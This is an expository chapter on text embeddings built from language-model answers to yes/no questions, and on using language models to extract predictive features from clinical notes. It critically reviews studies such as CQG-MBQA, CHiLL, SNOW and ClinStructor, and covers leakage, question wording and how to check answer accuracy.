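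### The 35-question follow-up

Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025), a team that overlaps heavily with the first, ran some of those experiments in *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*. They started with 606 questions and kept the 35 that a selection procedure chose most reliably. On the original three listeners, the 35 questions reached a correlation of 0.097, 13.9% above Eng1000. That puts Eng1000 at about 0.085, lower than in the 2024 table, so the two studies' absolute scores are not comparable.

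To test the maps, Singh and colleagues wrote two hours of synthetic stories in which each paragraph emphasised one of the questions, and scanned one of the listeners again. If the "location" map is right, paragraphs full of locations should activate the voxels where that question has a high weight. The average correlation between the weights and the new responses was 0.16 across the whole cortex. It was 0.43 in the 1% of voxels the model predicted best, but only 8 of the 35 questions passed a significance test in those voxels. The maps also agreed loosely with Neurosynth, an automated summary of the published fMRI literature. Neurosynth had a plausible matching keyword for 27 questions, and 26 of those correlations were positive, with an average of 0.17 across the 27. The weights therefore generalise to new stories and other people's experiments, but the evidence for most individual questions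 is weak.

The 35 questions beat LLaMA embeddings by an average of 12.0% across the three original listeners and five new ones, whereas LLaMA had been ahead in 2024. *Open reviews* (2026), a public referee report on the follow-up, gives several reasons for caution. LLaMA is clearly better for one of the three original listeners, and for another the questions lose their lead when the comparison uses all voxels instead of 100 patterns. LLaMA also saw only ten words at a time, which favors the questions. With five stories of training data, the reported advantage grows to 43%, but this is a difference of roughly 0.01 in correlation, and the team had already picked the 35 questions using the full training data.

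*Open reviews* also proposes shrinking the LLaMA embedding to 35 numbers with the same selection procedure, a test that would settle much of this. If the shrunken embedding did as well as the questions on small datasets, the advantage would come from having few features, not from readability.

The referee's deeper objection is that the maps depend on the choice of features. Replacing two features, such as "dialogue" and "relationship", with suitably scaled versions of their sum and difference leaves a linear model's predictions the same but changes its weights, and so the maps. The 35 questions are therefore one convenient way to describe what the voxels respond to, and the fit can't show that the brain divides language up this way. Early visual areas, for instance, get positive weights for texture and introspection even though the listeners only heard speech, which is hard to interpret.

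The questions did less well on recordings from electrodes placed directly on the brain, which track activity far faster than fMRI. *Open reviews* points out that a model using only the questions was among the weakest on those data. When Singh and colleagues combined the questions with measurements of the sound, the resulting model roughly matched GPT-2 XL, an older language model.

### The cost of asking, and the distilled answerer

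Each snippet in the brain study needs 674 answers. Benara and colleagues used 123,203 snippets to train a replacement that needs less compute, so they needed about 83 million answers. Each additional model or prompt in the average adds another 83 million. This is feasible for a laboratory because the answers and snippets are short. Reproducing all the paper's experiments takes about four days on 64 graphics processors, and the early exploration took about five times as much compute.

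The replacement is a distilled answerer, a small model trained to imitate the answering model. Benara and colleagues started from RoBERTa, a network similar to BERT, and gave it 674 outputs, one for each question, so that it answers every question in one pass over a snippet. They trained it on LLaMA-3's answers for the 123,203 snippets and used another 30,801 to decide when to stop training.

On the two test stories, the distilled answerer agreed with the language model on 88.5% of answers. Its answers predicted brain responses almost as well, with an average correlation of 0.111 for hard answers and 0.113 for soft ones, compared with 0.114 for the language models' own answers.

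At 88.5% agreement, about 78 of the 674 answers still differ for each snippet. Most questions get a "no" for most snippets, which makes high agreement easy to reach. If 12% of the language model's answers were "yes", a program that always returned "no" would agree 88% of the time. The paper doesn't report the actual share. The language model can also be wrong, and the 54 datasets on which Benara and colleagues tested the accuracy of their answering models contained no story snippets. Brain prediction tolerates such errors because each prediction pools many questions and several overlapping snippets, but this averaging doesn't help a nurse who checks one answer about one patient.

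The distilled answerer also reads only the snippet, not the question. One of its 674 outputs represents dialogue because it was trained on a language model's answers to "Does the sentence include dialogue?" The language model reads that question with the snippet, so rewording it can change the answer. To apply the new wording to the distilled answerer, an analyst has to collect new answers and train it again.

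### Questions that separate groups of texts

A general-purpose embedding has to work for texts and tasks that nobody had in mind when writing the questions. QA-Emb's approach of prompting for relevant questions did poorly in a small search test, where Benara and colleagues used 2,000 questions to match 3,000 search queries with the right documents. They measured mean reciprocal rank, the average over queries of a score that is 1 if the correct document ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on. QA-Emb scored 0.45, while BM25, a standard formula from the 1990s that counts matching words, scored 0.77. Adding the questions to BM25 raised its score slightly, to 0.80.

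Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, blame generic questions that get a "yes" for too many texts. Their method, CQG-MBQA, writes questions to tell groups of similar texts apart:

1. An opaque embedding model, UAE-Large, converts 6.8 million texts into lists of numbers, and a standard algorithm sorts them into 5,000 clusters.
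2. For each cluster, GPT-4o-mini sees 6 texts from inside it, 18 from the nearest clusters and 18 from elsewhere. It writes ten questions that should get a "yes" for all 6 and a "no" for the other 36.
3. GPT-4o-mini answers each question about ten fresh texts, 5 from the cluster and 5 from outside, to measure its quality.
4. The program keeps up to four of the best questions per cluster and drops any that are too similar to one it has already kept. This leaves 9,614 questions.

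Negative examples from neighbouring clusters do the most to make the questions specific. "Does it live in water?" is enough to separate whales and dolphins from giraffes and eagles. When the negatives also include sharks and rays, the question must be more specific, such as "Does the animal use echolocation to navigate and hunt?" That question is also useful for animals outside the original examples, such as bats.

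The quality of a question q is

quality(q) = (share of "yes" inside the cluster) − (share of "yes" outside it)

A question answered "yes" for four of the five inside texts and one of the five outside texts scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The highest possible score is 1, and a question answered "yes" for every text scores 0. With only ten texts, the score of a question whose true quality is 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.25, so chance often determines which of two similarly good questions scores higher.

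Answering all of these questions with a language model would be too expensive for a large collection. Sun and colleagues calculate the cost for 10,000 questions and 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web search results. At 20 questions per prompt, this would take 4.4 billion calls and cost $244,551 with GPT-4o-mini or about $7.3 million with the larger GPT-4o. Their distilled answerer costs $41, including $31 for the language model's answers on about 1,000 training texts per question. The rest is for renting an old graphics card.

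This distilled answerer is simpler than the one in the brain study. A frozen UAE-Large model turns the text into an opaque embedding. A separate network for each question, with one hidden layer of eight units, then converts the embedding into a probability of "yes", and a cut-off of 0.5 turns that probability into a 0 or a 1.

On texts outside its training data, the distilled answerer agreed with GPT-4o-mini 96% of the time. However, only 12% of GPT-4o-mini's answers were "yes", so always answering "no" would have given 88% agreement. The distilled answerer found 97% of GPT-4o-mini's "yes" answers, but GPT-4o-mini agreed with only 74% of the distilled answerer's own "yes" answers. Half of the sampled texts for each question came from that question's own cluster. Even if every "yes" from GPT-4o-mini was for one of those texts, fewer than a quarter of them would have got a "yes", although the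 prompt specified questions that fit all the examples.

### How much a person has to read

Programs usually compare two embeddings by cosine similarity. For lists of zeros and ones this has a simple form:

similarity = (questions with "yes" for both texts) / √(number of "yes" for text A × number of "yes" for text B)

If one text has 400 "yes" answers, the other has 625, and they share 300, the similarity is 300/500 = 0.6. The list of 300 shared questions explains this score. Sun and colleagues call the length of this list the cognitive load and use it to measure interpretability, where lower is better.

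For sentence pairs from seven standard datasets, CQG-MBQA had an average cognitive load of 449. A comparison version with 10,654 questions, written in the style of QA-Emb and answered by the same kind of distilled model, had a load of 1,467. This is an improvement, but 449 questions are still too many to read to find out why two sentences are similar. The measure also ignores questions with a "yes" for only one of the texts, such as the 425 in the example above, even though they explain why the similarity isn't higher. A set of questions that always got a "no" would be useless but have a perfect load of zero. The measure gives only the length of an explanation, and no readers took part to test whether people understand it.

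Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, try to shorten the list. They sort the same 6.8 million texts into 40 broad clusters, split each into five, and repeat the split twice more. At each level they write questions with the contrastive method and filter them by the same quality formula. The questions become more specific at each level, and there are 861 at the second, 3,462 at the third and 13,914 at the fourth.

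Each question also gets a parent on the level above. A program rewrites the questions as statements, and a model trained to judge whether one statement implies another picks the most likely parent. The system still computes similarity scores from the detailed questions, but it shows the reader their parents as the explanation. Several detailed questions often share a parent, so this list is shorter. Oda and colleagues also extend cognitive load to clustering and search. For a cluster, it is the number of questions with a "yes" for every text in it, and for a search, it is the number with a "yes" for both the query and the top result.

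The table compares these embeddings on three tasks, each scored out of 100. The similarity score is the rank correlation with human ratings of sentence pairs. The clustering score measures how well automatic groups match the known topics, and the retrieval score measures how high relevant documents rank in a search. The question-based embeddings use a cut-off of 0.5.

| Embedding | Questions | Similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
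|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-Large (opaque) | – | 85.9 | 42.1 | 56.2 |
| BM25 (matching words) | – | – | – | 43.2 |
| Hierarchy, level 4 | 13,914 | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| Hierarchy, level 3 | 3,462 | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| Hierarchy, level 2 | 861 | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |
| CQG-MBQA | 9,614 | 77.6 | 35.5 | 30.0 |
| QA-Emb style | 10,654 | 65.2 | 29.0 | 17.2 |

How the questions are generated matters more than how many there are. The 861 contrastive questions on level 2 score nine points higher on similarity than 10,654 questions in the style of QA-Emb, and they also do better on clustering. Going from 3,462 to 13,914 questions adds only half a point on similarity, which is why Oda and colleagues recommend the third level. The hierarchy itself doesn't raise the scores, since CQG-MBQA did about as well as level 4 when they rebuilt it with the same filter.

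Retrieval is the exception and suffers most from having fewer questions, presumably because a search often depends on a specific name or number that no general question covers. All the question-based embeddings perform clearly worse than BM25, whose results can be explained by a short list of matching words, so there is little reason to use yes/no questions for plain document search.

Replacing detailed questions with their parents makes the explanation shorter but somewhat less accurate. For many pairs of levels, the model that chose the parents judged that only about two thirds of the detailed questions imply the question that replaces them. In an example about low blood pressure, the system replaces "Is the information provided related to health or medical conditions?" with "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?" A text about the price of insulin would get a "yes" to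 the first and probably a "no" to the second. The procedure doesn't check the answer to the parent question before showing it, so a reader may see a shared property that neither text has.

### Answers predicted from an opaque embedding

CQG-MBQA and the hierarchy are both meant as interpretable alternatives to opaque embeddings, but both are built on an opaque embedding. At run time, UAE-Large converts the text into 1,024 unlabeled numbers. The small networks then predict from these numbers how a language model would have answered each question, without having one read the question and the text. Two texts with nearly the same UAE-Large embedding will therefore get nearly the same answers, whatever the questions are.

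The claim still holds in part, because the similarity score depends only on the zeros and ones, so a reader who has the answers can reproduce it exactly. By Rudin's argument, a separate explanation of UAE-Large's own scores could not be guaranteed to reproduce them exactly. The claim is weaker for the answers themselves. A language model at least processes the question and the text together before answering "yes" to "Is the research based on data collected from human participants?" A "yes" from the distilled answerer means that the text's embedding resembles those of texts that got a "yes" in training. A paper about a drug trial in mice could therefore get a wrong "yes", since its embedding may well resemble those of papers about trials in people.

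The choice of cut-off makes this worse. Oda and colleagues found that scores on all three tasks were highest with a cut-off of about 0.3, which counts a text as a "yes" even when the network gives "no" more than twice the probability. The low cut-off helps because a probability of 0.35 for "Is this about health?" still carries some information about the topic. This is close to leakage, because the stored "yes" is useful to the program but isn't the answer a person would give. Oda and colleagues warn that a low cut-off can make the embedding differ from human judgement and become less reliable. A higher cut-off gives fewer doubtful answers and a shorter list to read, but it lowers the scores.

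Even a cut-off of 0.5 can let through a "yes" that is probably wrong. In training CQG-MBQA, Sun and colleagues gave each "yes" about 7.5 times the weight of a "no" because "yes" answers were rare. With that weighting, a perfectly trained network's output passes 0.5 once the true chance of a "yes" from GPT-4o-mini exceeds 1/(1 + 7.5), or about 12%. This fits the test results, where the distilled answerer missed almost no "yes" answers, but about a quarter of those it gave were wrong.

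Errors compound when two texts are compared. If 74% of the stored "yes" answers are right and errors on the two texts are independent, only 55% of the shared questions should have a "yes" for both. Similar texts probably share their errors, which would raise that figure, but a reader who trusts the list will still accept many "yes" answers where GPT-4o-mini would answer "no".

Neither paper tests a cheap remedy, which is to build the embeddings with the distilled answerer and have a language model recheck the answers whenever somebody asks for an explanation. For a typical pair with 449 shared questions, at 20 questions per prompt, the recheck takes 23 prompts for each text, or 46 in all. At the prices in Sun and colleagues' estimate, and for texts as short as those passages, that costs about a quarter of a cent. The recheck would show which of the shared questions the language model confirms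 and how much of the similarity score remains without the others.

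## Extracting features from clinical notes

Hospitals are an obvious place to use feature questions because so much of what their staff know about patients exists only as prose. But a doctor may act on the answer to any one question, and a clinical risk model has far fewer questions than a general-purpose embedding.

A patient's electronic record contains free-text notes as well as coded fields, such as laboratory values and the diagnosis codes hospitals use for billing. Many important facts appear only in the notes. *Longitudinal Language-Model Reasoning Enables Automated Labeling of Lung Cancer Recurrence*, from May 2026, points out that records rarely have a single field for whether a cancer has come back, so someone has to infer it from scan reports, pathology findings and doctors' assessments spread over months or years. Billing codes and disease registries are easier to use, but they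 miss cases and give imprecise dates.

### The first test, on a single graphics card

McInerney and colleagues built CHiLL in 2023 so that a doctor could define a feature by writing a question, without reading thousands of records to fill in the values. They avoided commercial language models because outsiders can't inspect them and using one means sending patient records to another company. Instead, they used Flan-T5 to answer the questions, running it on one graphics card.

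The records came from MIMIC, a public collection of anonymised hospital data. For three tasks, McInerney and colleagues took the ten most common diagnosis codes and asked of each, "Does this mean the patient has [the code's description]?", along with their two broader questions. The team could check the answers against the codes, though a hospital that already has the codes wouldn't need to extract them. For the fourth task, they used the radiologist's 105 questions to sort chest X-ray reports under 12 labels, such as pneumonia and fracture.

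The answers agreed with the diagnosis codes well above chance, though less well than models trained specifically to predict codes. Some of the disagreement comes from errors in the codes. For the X-ray questions, the radiologist annotated 50 reports by hand, and the soft answers matched these annotations much better than they matched the codes. Fifty reports are few for 105 questions, and some findings never occurred in them, so the team could not calculate an AUROC for those questions.

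The predictions were weaker than those of less readable models. These are the AUROCs, with soft answers for the feature questions:

| Inputs to the model | Which conditions | Readmission | Death in hospital | X-ray labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature questions (12, or 105 for X-rays) | 0.719 | 0.626 | 0.806 | 0.889 |
| Ten diagnosis codes | 0.798 | 0.645 | 0.697 | – |
| Counts of 100 words | 0.697 | 0.613 | 0.787 | 0.881 |
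| Counts of 30,000 words | 0.830 | 0.694 | 0.872 | 0.952 |
| BERT trained on clinical text | 0.820 | 0.661 | 0.874 | 0.991 |

The questions did slightly better than 100 word counts on every task, but did worse than 30,000 word counts by between 0.06 and 0.11. The X-ray task favors word counts because a program produced its labels by searching the same reports, so the name of the label often appears in the text, where a word-based model can find it. On readmission and death, the questions did worse than the 30,000 word counts because 12 questions left out a lot of what the notes contained.

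### Do the weights make sense to a doctor?

Before seeing any results, the radiologist had marked which of the 105 questions should support each X-ray label. For each label, McInerney and colleagues ranked the questions by their fitted weights and used AUROC to measure how well the ranking put the relevant questions first. The average was 0.67, and ten of the 12 labels scored above 0.5, the value expected from a random ranking. The only perfect score was for an enlarged central chest, which had just one relevant question. Without that label, the average is 0.64. Overall, the weights matched the radiologist's judgment better than chance, but not closely.

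Wrong answers from the language model can distort a feature's weight as well as individual predictions. In the readmission model, narrowing of the heart's arteries (coronary atherosclerosis) had one of the largest weights, which made little clinical sense. It did not rank near the top when the team used the hospital's own codes instead, so they suspect that Flan-T5 answered the question badly.

Another odd weight may have come from the way radiologists write. A dark area at the top of the lung suggests air around the lung, which can cause part of it to collapse. Answering "yes" to the question about this dark area should therefore support the label for partial collapse, but the fitted weight counted against it. McInerney and colleagues suspect that radiologists who find something as urgent as air around the lung often don't report the collapse as well. If so, the weight correctly describes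 what radiologists report, but it would mislead a reader who took it as a fact about lungs.

Being able to read the model also helped the team find a mislabeled report. The model had predicted fluid in the lungs for a report that didn't carry that label. The radiologist looked at the features behind the prediction, reread the report and concluded that the label was wrong.

### From fixed questions to cooperating agents

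*SNOW* (Scalable Note-to-Outcome Workflow), which a team at Stanford University introduced in 2025, checks and corrects answers before they enter the final model, a step CHiLL lacked. It divides the work among several language-model agents. One proposes features, and others extract the values, check them and combine them. If the values fail the check, the system extracts them again. In one published example, it re-extracted a feature twice before accepting it.

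The first test involved 147 men with prostate cancer, and the task was to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. Clinicians had already gone through the men's notes by hand and recorded details of each biopsy sample, such as how much of it was cancerous. Many of these features are numbers rather than yes/no answers. In the first version of the study, the AUROCs were:

| Inputs | AUROC |
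|---|---|
| Without the notes | 0.691 |
| Plus the clinicians' features, extracted by a language model | 0.732 |
| Plus features that SNOW defined and extracted | 0.761 |
| Plus the clinicians' features, extracted by hand | 0.771 |

The second and fourth rows use the same feature definitions, so the gap of 0.039 is an estimate of how much the language model's extraction errors lower the score, though a very rough one with only 147 patients. In the latest version, SNOW scores 0.767 and the manual features 0.762, which reverses their order, and the data aren't sufficient to determine which is better.

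The saving in labour is clearer. SNOW filled in the table in 12 hours, with five hours of clinicians' time. The team puts those five hours at about one forty-eighth of the manual effort, which implies about 240 hours of reading for 147 patients. However, SNOW was modelled on the clinicians' work on these same patients, so the comparison favours it. The latest version adds a more independent test on 2,084 patients with a form of heart failure. SNOW's features predicted death within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.851 and death within a year with 0.763, both better than the coded data or opaque embeddings of the notes. Nobody extracted features by hand for this group, so SNOW can't be compared with expert work there.

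Other teams divide the work in the same way. The review *From assistance to autonomy* describes ClinNoteAgents, which extracted clinical and social risk factors for readmission from 3,544 notes about 2,065 heart-failure patients. ClinNoteAgents shortened the text by 60% to 90% while keeping most of the information that predicts readmission.

### The whole procedure in one study

A study of patients on ventilators, published in September 2026, takes a simpler route and is a good model for an ordinary hospital project. Chaiken, Khowal and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Extubation Failure Prediction with LLM-Derived Features from Respiratory Therapy Clinical Notes*, wanted to predict which patients would die or need the ventilator again within seven days of coming off it. This happened to 647 of 3,243 patients, or 20%. Earlier models had used only charted data such as oxygen levels. But the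 respiratory therapists who look after these patients also write notes about how well they cough and how much mucus they produce, and both affect whether a patient can keep the airway clear. The team worked as follows:

1. They set the prediction at the moment when the patient comes off the ventilator and used the therapists' notes from the 12 hours before it. About 77% of the patients had at least one such note.
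2. With advice from lung specialists, they defined 15 features about coughing, mucus, suctioning, breath sounds and "cuff leak", which is air escaping around the breathing tube when staff deflate its seal.
3. Two of the authors labelled 400 notes, and two lung specialists corrected the labels. The team used 200 of these notes to improve the prompts and kept the other 200 for measuring accuracy.
4. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, read each note along with a few labelled excerpts. It chose from a fixed set of answers, one of which meant that the note didn't mention the feature.
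5. The team scored each feature by macro F1. F1 combines the share of true cases that the model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right, and "macro" means averaging F1 over the possible answers so that rare answers count as much as common ones. Scores ranged from 0.99 for thick mucus to 0.52 for spontaneous coughing.
6. They dropped spontaneous coughing and the suctioning features, because the answers were inaccurate or largely repeated another feature. The rest became nine numbers in a logistic regression, next to the charted data.

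Adding the notes raised the AUROC from 0.733 (95% interval 0.684 to 0.783) to 0.752 (0.703 to 0.794). The intervals mostly overlap, so the gain is plausible but unproven. Chaiken and colleagues calculate that a hospital that wants to catch 74% of failures would have about five fewer false alarms per 100 patients if it used the notes.

The reported gain was larger among patients who had notes, from 0.699 to 0.750, but this figure seems unreliable. In the same group, the notes added only 0.019 when the model had no medication data, and medication data added 0.003 without the notes. It's hard to see why a simple weighted sum should gain 0.054 from having both.

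The choice of patients affected the AUROC more than the notes did. The main analysis included only patients who had been on a ventilator for at least 24 hours. Including those ventilated for as little as one hour raised the AUROC from 0.752 to 0.796, because patients who need a ventilator only briefly are at low risk and easy to classify. This increase doesn't help doctors with the difficult cases. AUROCs from two studies are therefore comparable only if both chose their patients in the same way.

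### How much of a note survives fifty questions

Comparing a model that uses the answers with one that uses the whole note roughly shows how much information the questions miss. ClinStructor makes this comparison for predicting deaths in intensive care. A language model processed 1,000 admission notes, half from patients who died, proposed 20 questions per note and scored each question's importance. A program merged questions with the same wording or one-word name, added up their scores and kept the top 50. The answers are short texts rather than yes or no, so the answer to "What is the patient's physical exam status?" can be a whole sentence.

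The same fine-tuned language models then learned to predict death either from the 50 answers or from the full notes. When Llama 3.3 wrote and answered the questions, the best AUROC was 0.860 from the answers and 0.889 from the notes. With Qwen 2.5, the figures were 0.869 and 0.882. The answers therefore keep most of the useful information in the notes, even though 40% of Llama's answers and 50% of Qwen's were "N/A". The ten questions Llama ranked highest reached 0.849 on their own, but Qwen's top ten reached only 0.741, so a language model's ranking is not a reliable way to choose a short list of questions.

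In *ClinStructor*, a reader can't see how the answers combine. The same team addressed this in a follow-up, K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025), in *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text*. Their model, CALM, processes each question and answer separately and produces one contribution from each. The score for an outcome is

z = (1/M) × (c1 + c2 + … + cM) + b

where M is the number of questions, ci is the contribution of the i-th answer and b is a constant. A doctor can see that the answer about kidney disease raised the risk and by how much. Across seven language models, this reduced the AUROC by between 0.010 and 0.029. It is a partial solution, because the step from the text of an answer to its contribution still happens inside a neural network. A yes/no question with a fixed weight has no such hidden step after the answer.

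CALM also works on the eight original sections of an admission note, such as the medical history. With the largest model, it reached 0.862 on the sections and 0.842 on the 50 answers. But a doctor can't use a single number for an entire medical history to tell which part raised the risk.

### Accuracy against chart review

Researchers usually check extracted features against chart review, in which people read the records and fill in a form. Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, had chart reviews for 10,659 adults admitted to a hospital in Calgary. They measured sensitivity, the share of patients with a condition that the model finds, and positive predictive value, the share of its "yes" answers that are right. As an illustration, the last two columns of this table apply the averages to a condition that 100 of 1,000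 patients have.

| Model | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Cases found | Wrong "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 0.40 | 97 | about 146 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.96 | 0.70 | 96 | about 41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 81 | about 24 |

The smallest model found nearly every case, but most of its "yes" answers were wrong. If a feature built from these answers has a positive weight, it mostly raises the predicted risk of people who don't have the condition. The results also varied considerably between conditions, and each model had its own weaknesses, so an analyst can't use an average over all conditions to judge whether a particular question works.

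Accuracy depends heavily on the kind of question. *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes*, from July 2026, reported good results for diabetes and obesity, which doctors document often and in plain terms, and weaker results for pain and family history. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, from August 2026, MedGemma 3 extracted 69.3% of values correctly and Llama 3.3 extracted 59.4%. Neither model returned any values for three of the variables. Two of these, the location and behaviour of the disease, require clinical judgement, and the third, family history of cancer, may be scattered over several notes.

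People make mistakes in chart review too. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, from March 2026, reports that a model's entries matched 83.8% of the values that a cancer clinic had recorded in its routine work. A manual check found that about 7.5% of the clinic's values were wrong, so a perfect model would have matched about 92.5% of them.

It may be fairer to compare models with the staff who now extract this information. *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026) tested 22 models on extracting eight variables from 2,416 reports of stroke procedures at three hospitals. Llama 3.3 70B did better than staff without clinical training on seven of the eight variables and about as well as junior medical students. Experts examined the cases where the entries disagreed, so errors shared by the model and the staff would not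 have been caught.

Most of these tests used open models released in 2024 or 2025, and current models would probably do better. A better model still can't recover a fact that nobody wrote down or prevent mistakes caused by choosing the wrong notes or wording a question badly.

### Choosing which notes the model may read

A prediction is useful only if it relies on text that existed when the hospital needed it. Past records also contain later text, some of which gives away the outcome. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) examines models that predict which patients will go home the day after spine surgery. Staff plan discharges in advance, so a note may already contain the plan. For patients who went home the next day, the study kept only notes from the day of surgery. For the others, it excluded notes from the day before discharge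 onwards. The remaining planning language was deliberately left in place to find out which words the model relied on.

That rule for longer stays counts backwards from the discharge date, which nobody knows at the time of the prediction. If patients with long stays contribute notes from their third day, the model can identify them from any mention of that day. A single cut-off for everyone, such as midnight after the operation, is safer.

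Notes written before a correct cut-off time can still leak the outcome, because the writer may already know it. For their head-injury model, Feng and colleagues used only the history and examination section of the doctors' notes, and included triage and nursing notes only if staff wrote them before the CT scan. The question about a brain bleed still leaked the outcome, and removing the children who arrived with a diagnosis or scan reduced the number of positive cases from 400 to 304.

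Discharge summaries cause the same problem, because doctors write them at the end of the stay. ClinStructor's admission notes are discharge summaries cut down to the sections with information available at admission. This removes sentences such as "the patient has passed away". But the doctor who wrote the medical history knew how the stay had ended, and may have included details that seemed important only afterwards.

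Copied text is harder to notice. Doctors often start a note by copying the previous one, so "weak cough" from Monday can still be there on Thursday, when the patient is coughing well. A 12-hour window doesn't exclude the old finding, because the new note has a new timestamp. An analyst can compare each note with the one before it and mark the sentences that haven't changed. The answering model should then rely on the new sentences for symptoms that change from day to day, though repetition is harmless for lasting facts, such as a pacemaker.

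### Negation, relatives and missing information

The Portuguese study lists several difficulties for language models, including negation that covers more than one symptom, as in "no chest pain, cough or fever", and pronouns that refer to something several sentences earlier. Models also have to distinguish conditions that a doctor has confirmed from those that the patient denies or a doctor is only considering. For example, "Mother had diabetes, rule out diabetes in patient" mentions the disease twice without establishing that the patient has it. A carefully worded question can prevent some of these errors: "Has a doctor confirmed that the patient has diabetes? Do not count relatives or suspected diagnoses."

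Often the note doesn't mention the subject at all. The answering model can report this if "not mentioned" is one of the permitted answers, but the final model needs a number. Chaiken and colleagues used these codes:

| Feature | Not mentioned | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cough strength | 0 | weak −1, strong 1 |
| Amount of mucus | 0 | low 1, medium 2, high 3 |
| Cuff leak | 0 | absent 0, present 1 |

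Each row contains an assumption. The first puts an unmentioned cough halfway between weak and strong. The second treats unmentioned mucus as less than a low amount. The third gives the same value to a patient without a cuff leak and a patient whose therapist wrote nothing about it, although the absence of a leak can be a sign that the airway is swollen. This third assumption probably had little effect in this study, since cuff leak appeared in the notes of only 152 patients.

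Using more than one column avoids these assumptions. For cough strength, one column can record whether the note describes a weak cough and another whether it describes a strong one, with 0 in both if the note describes neither. The regression then estimates a separate weight for each column, but the additional weight is hard to estimate when few notes mention the feature.

Missing information can predict the outcome. If therapists describe a cough mainly when they are worried about it, patients with no description will do better on average. A model can use this pattern, but the weight then reflects the therapists' habits. Feng and colleagues' first head-injury model had a similar feature, a question about whether a note mentioned the coma scale.

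### One note, two wordings

Feng and colleagues dealt with the coma-scale problem by starting every question with "Does the note mention the patient having...". This directs the question at the patient rather than at the style of the note, but it also turns every omission into a "no". An invented discharge note shows the effect:

"Widowed, manages by herself at home. Daughter staying until Sunday. Ran out of heart tablets last week. Never smoked."

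With the first wording, "Does this patient live alone?", the answering model has to infer the answer. It will probably return "yes", because the patient is a widow who manages by herself and her daughter is leaving soon, but it could return "no", because the daughter is there now. With the second wording, "Does the note mention the patient living alone?", the literal answer is "no", since no sentence mentions it.

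This patient has missed medication and doesn't smoke. The readmission model introduced earlier gives her a 50% risk if the answer about living alone is "yes" and a 23% risk if it is "no". The note and the weights are the same in both cases, and a reasonable person could defend either answer.

The second wording is easier to check, because a nurse only has to look for a sentence. But it groups this widow with a man whose note describes the wife who looks after him. The first wording separates the two but relies on the answering model's judgement. The analyst has to use the same wording when fitting the transparent model and when applying it, because the weight of 1.2 was fitted to the answers that wording produced.

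Both wordings also leave out the time period. The outcome is readmission within 30 days, so the question should cover that period. A better question is "Will another adult live with the patient throughout the month after discharge? Answer yes, no or not mentioned." For this note the answer is "no", because the daughter leaves on Sunday and the patient otherwise manages by herself. For a note that describes only a chest infection, the answer is "not mentioned", so the final model can treat the two patients differently.

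### Privacy and moving to another hospital

Running the answering model on the hospital's own computers keeps the notes inside the hospital. CHiLL and ClinStructor both did this, and Martin and colleagues worked in a secure computing environment. Running the model locally limits the choice to open models that fit the available hardware, and the Calgary results show that a very small model can produce many false "yes" answers. A hospital can instead use a cloud service under a suitable contract. For their follow-up, K and colleagues used Google's Gemini through a cloud service that meets the conditions for using MIMIC data. The finished table of answers also needs protection, since a row with 50 facts about a patient can identify that person even without a name.

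*ClinStructor* argues that asking the same questions about every note should help a model work in other hospitals, where notes look different. This is plausible, but the experiments used only MIMIC data. SNOW moved from prostate cancer to heart failure without special adjustment, but it generated new features for the new patients. This shows that the procedure can be reused, but doesn't show that a fitted model will work elsewhere.

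Hospitals differ in their patients as well as their notes. In Feng and colleagues' head-injury study, loss of consciousness separated the cases well at a trauma centre that receives severely injured children, but not at the second site, which sees a broader mix of patients. The feature's weight was wrong for the second site, so rewording the question would not have helped.

Before using a model at a new hospital, an analyst can have clinicians label a few hundred local notes and compare the shares of "yes", "no" and "not mentioned" with those in the original data. Suppose 40% of the original notes don't mention who lives with the patient, but the new hospital's form has a line for it, which is blank in only 5% of notes. The feature means something different there, even if every answer is correct, and the analyst should fit the weights again on local patients.

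## Testing whether the answers are accurate and consistent

A final model can rank patients well even when some of the answers it uses are wrong, so the analyst has to check the answers separately from the AUROC. Answer accuracy is how often the answering model agrees with reference answers from people or records. Answer consistency is how often the answer stays the same when somebody repeats or rewords the question, or replaces the answering model. Consistency takes much less work to measure because nobody has to read the texts, but it doesn't show that the answers are accurate, since a model that answers "no" to every question is perfectly consistent.

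### Collecting reference answers

The test begins with a sample of texts for each question. If 2% of patients have a condition, a random sample of 200 notes contains about four cases, which is too few. A better method is to sample separately from the texts the answering model marked "yes" and those it marked "no".

At least two people who know the subject then independently answer the question about each sampled text. They should read exactly the text that the model read, but not see the model's answer or the outcome, because either could influence them. The analyst records how often their answers differ before they discuss the differences and settle on a reference answer.

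Two numbers describe the answering model's accuracy on a question:

sensitivity = texts where both the model and the reference say "yes" / texts where the reference says "yes"

specificity = texts where both the model and the reference say "no" / texts where the reference says "no"

Suppose the language model answers "yes" to "Does this patient live alone?" for 200 of 2,000 notes and "no" for the other 1,800. People check 100 notes from each group. They confirm 80 of the "yes" answers and find that 5 of the "no" answers should have been "yes". Each checked "yes" represents two notes and each checked "no" represents 18, so the counts have to be scaled up to the full set. The model then has an estimated 160 correct "yes" answers and 90 incorrect "no" answers, which gives a sensitivity of 160/250, or 64%. Its specificity is 1,710/1,750, or 98%. Without the scaling, its sensitivity would wrongly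 be calculated as 80/85, or 94%.

About 93.5% of all the answers are right, but the model misses more than a third of the patients who live alone. This miss rate is a rough estimate because it is based on only five missed cases. The 95% interval for sensitivity, the share of patients living alone whom the model identifies, runs from 44% to 84%. Checking more of the "no" answers would narrow it.

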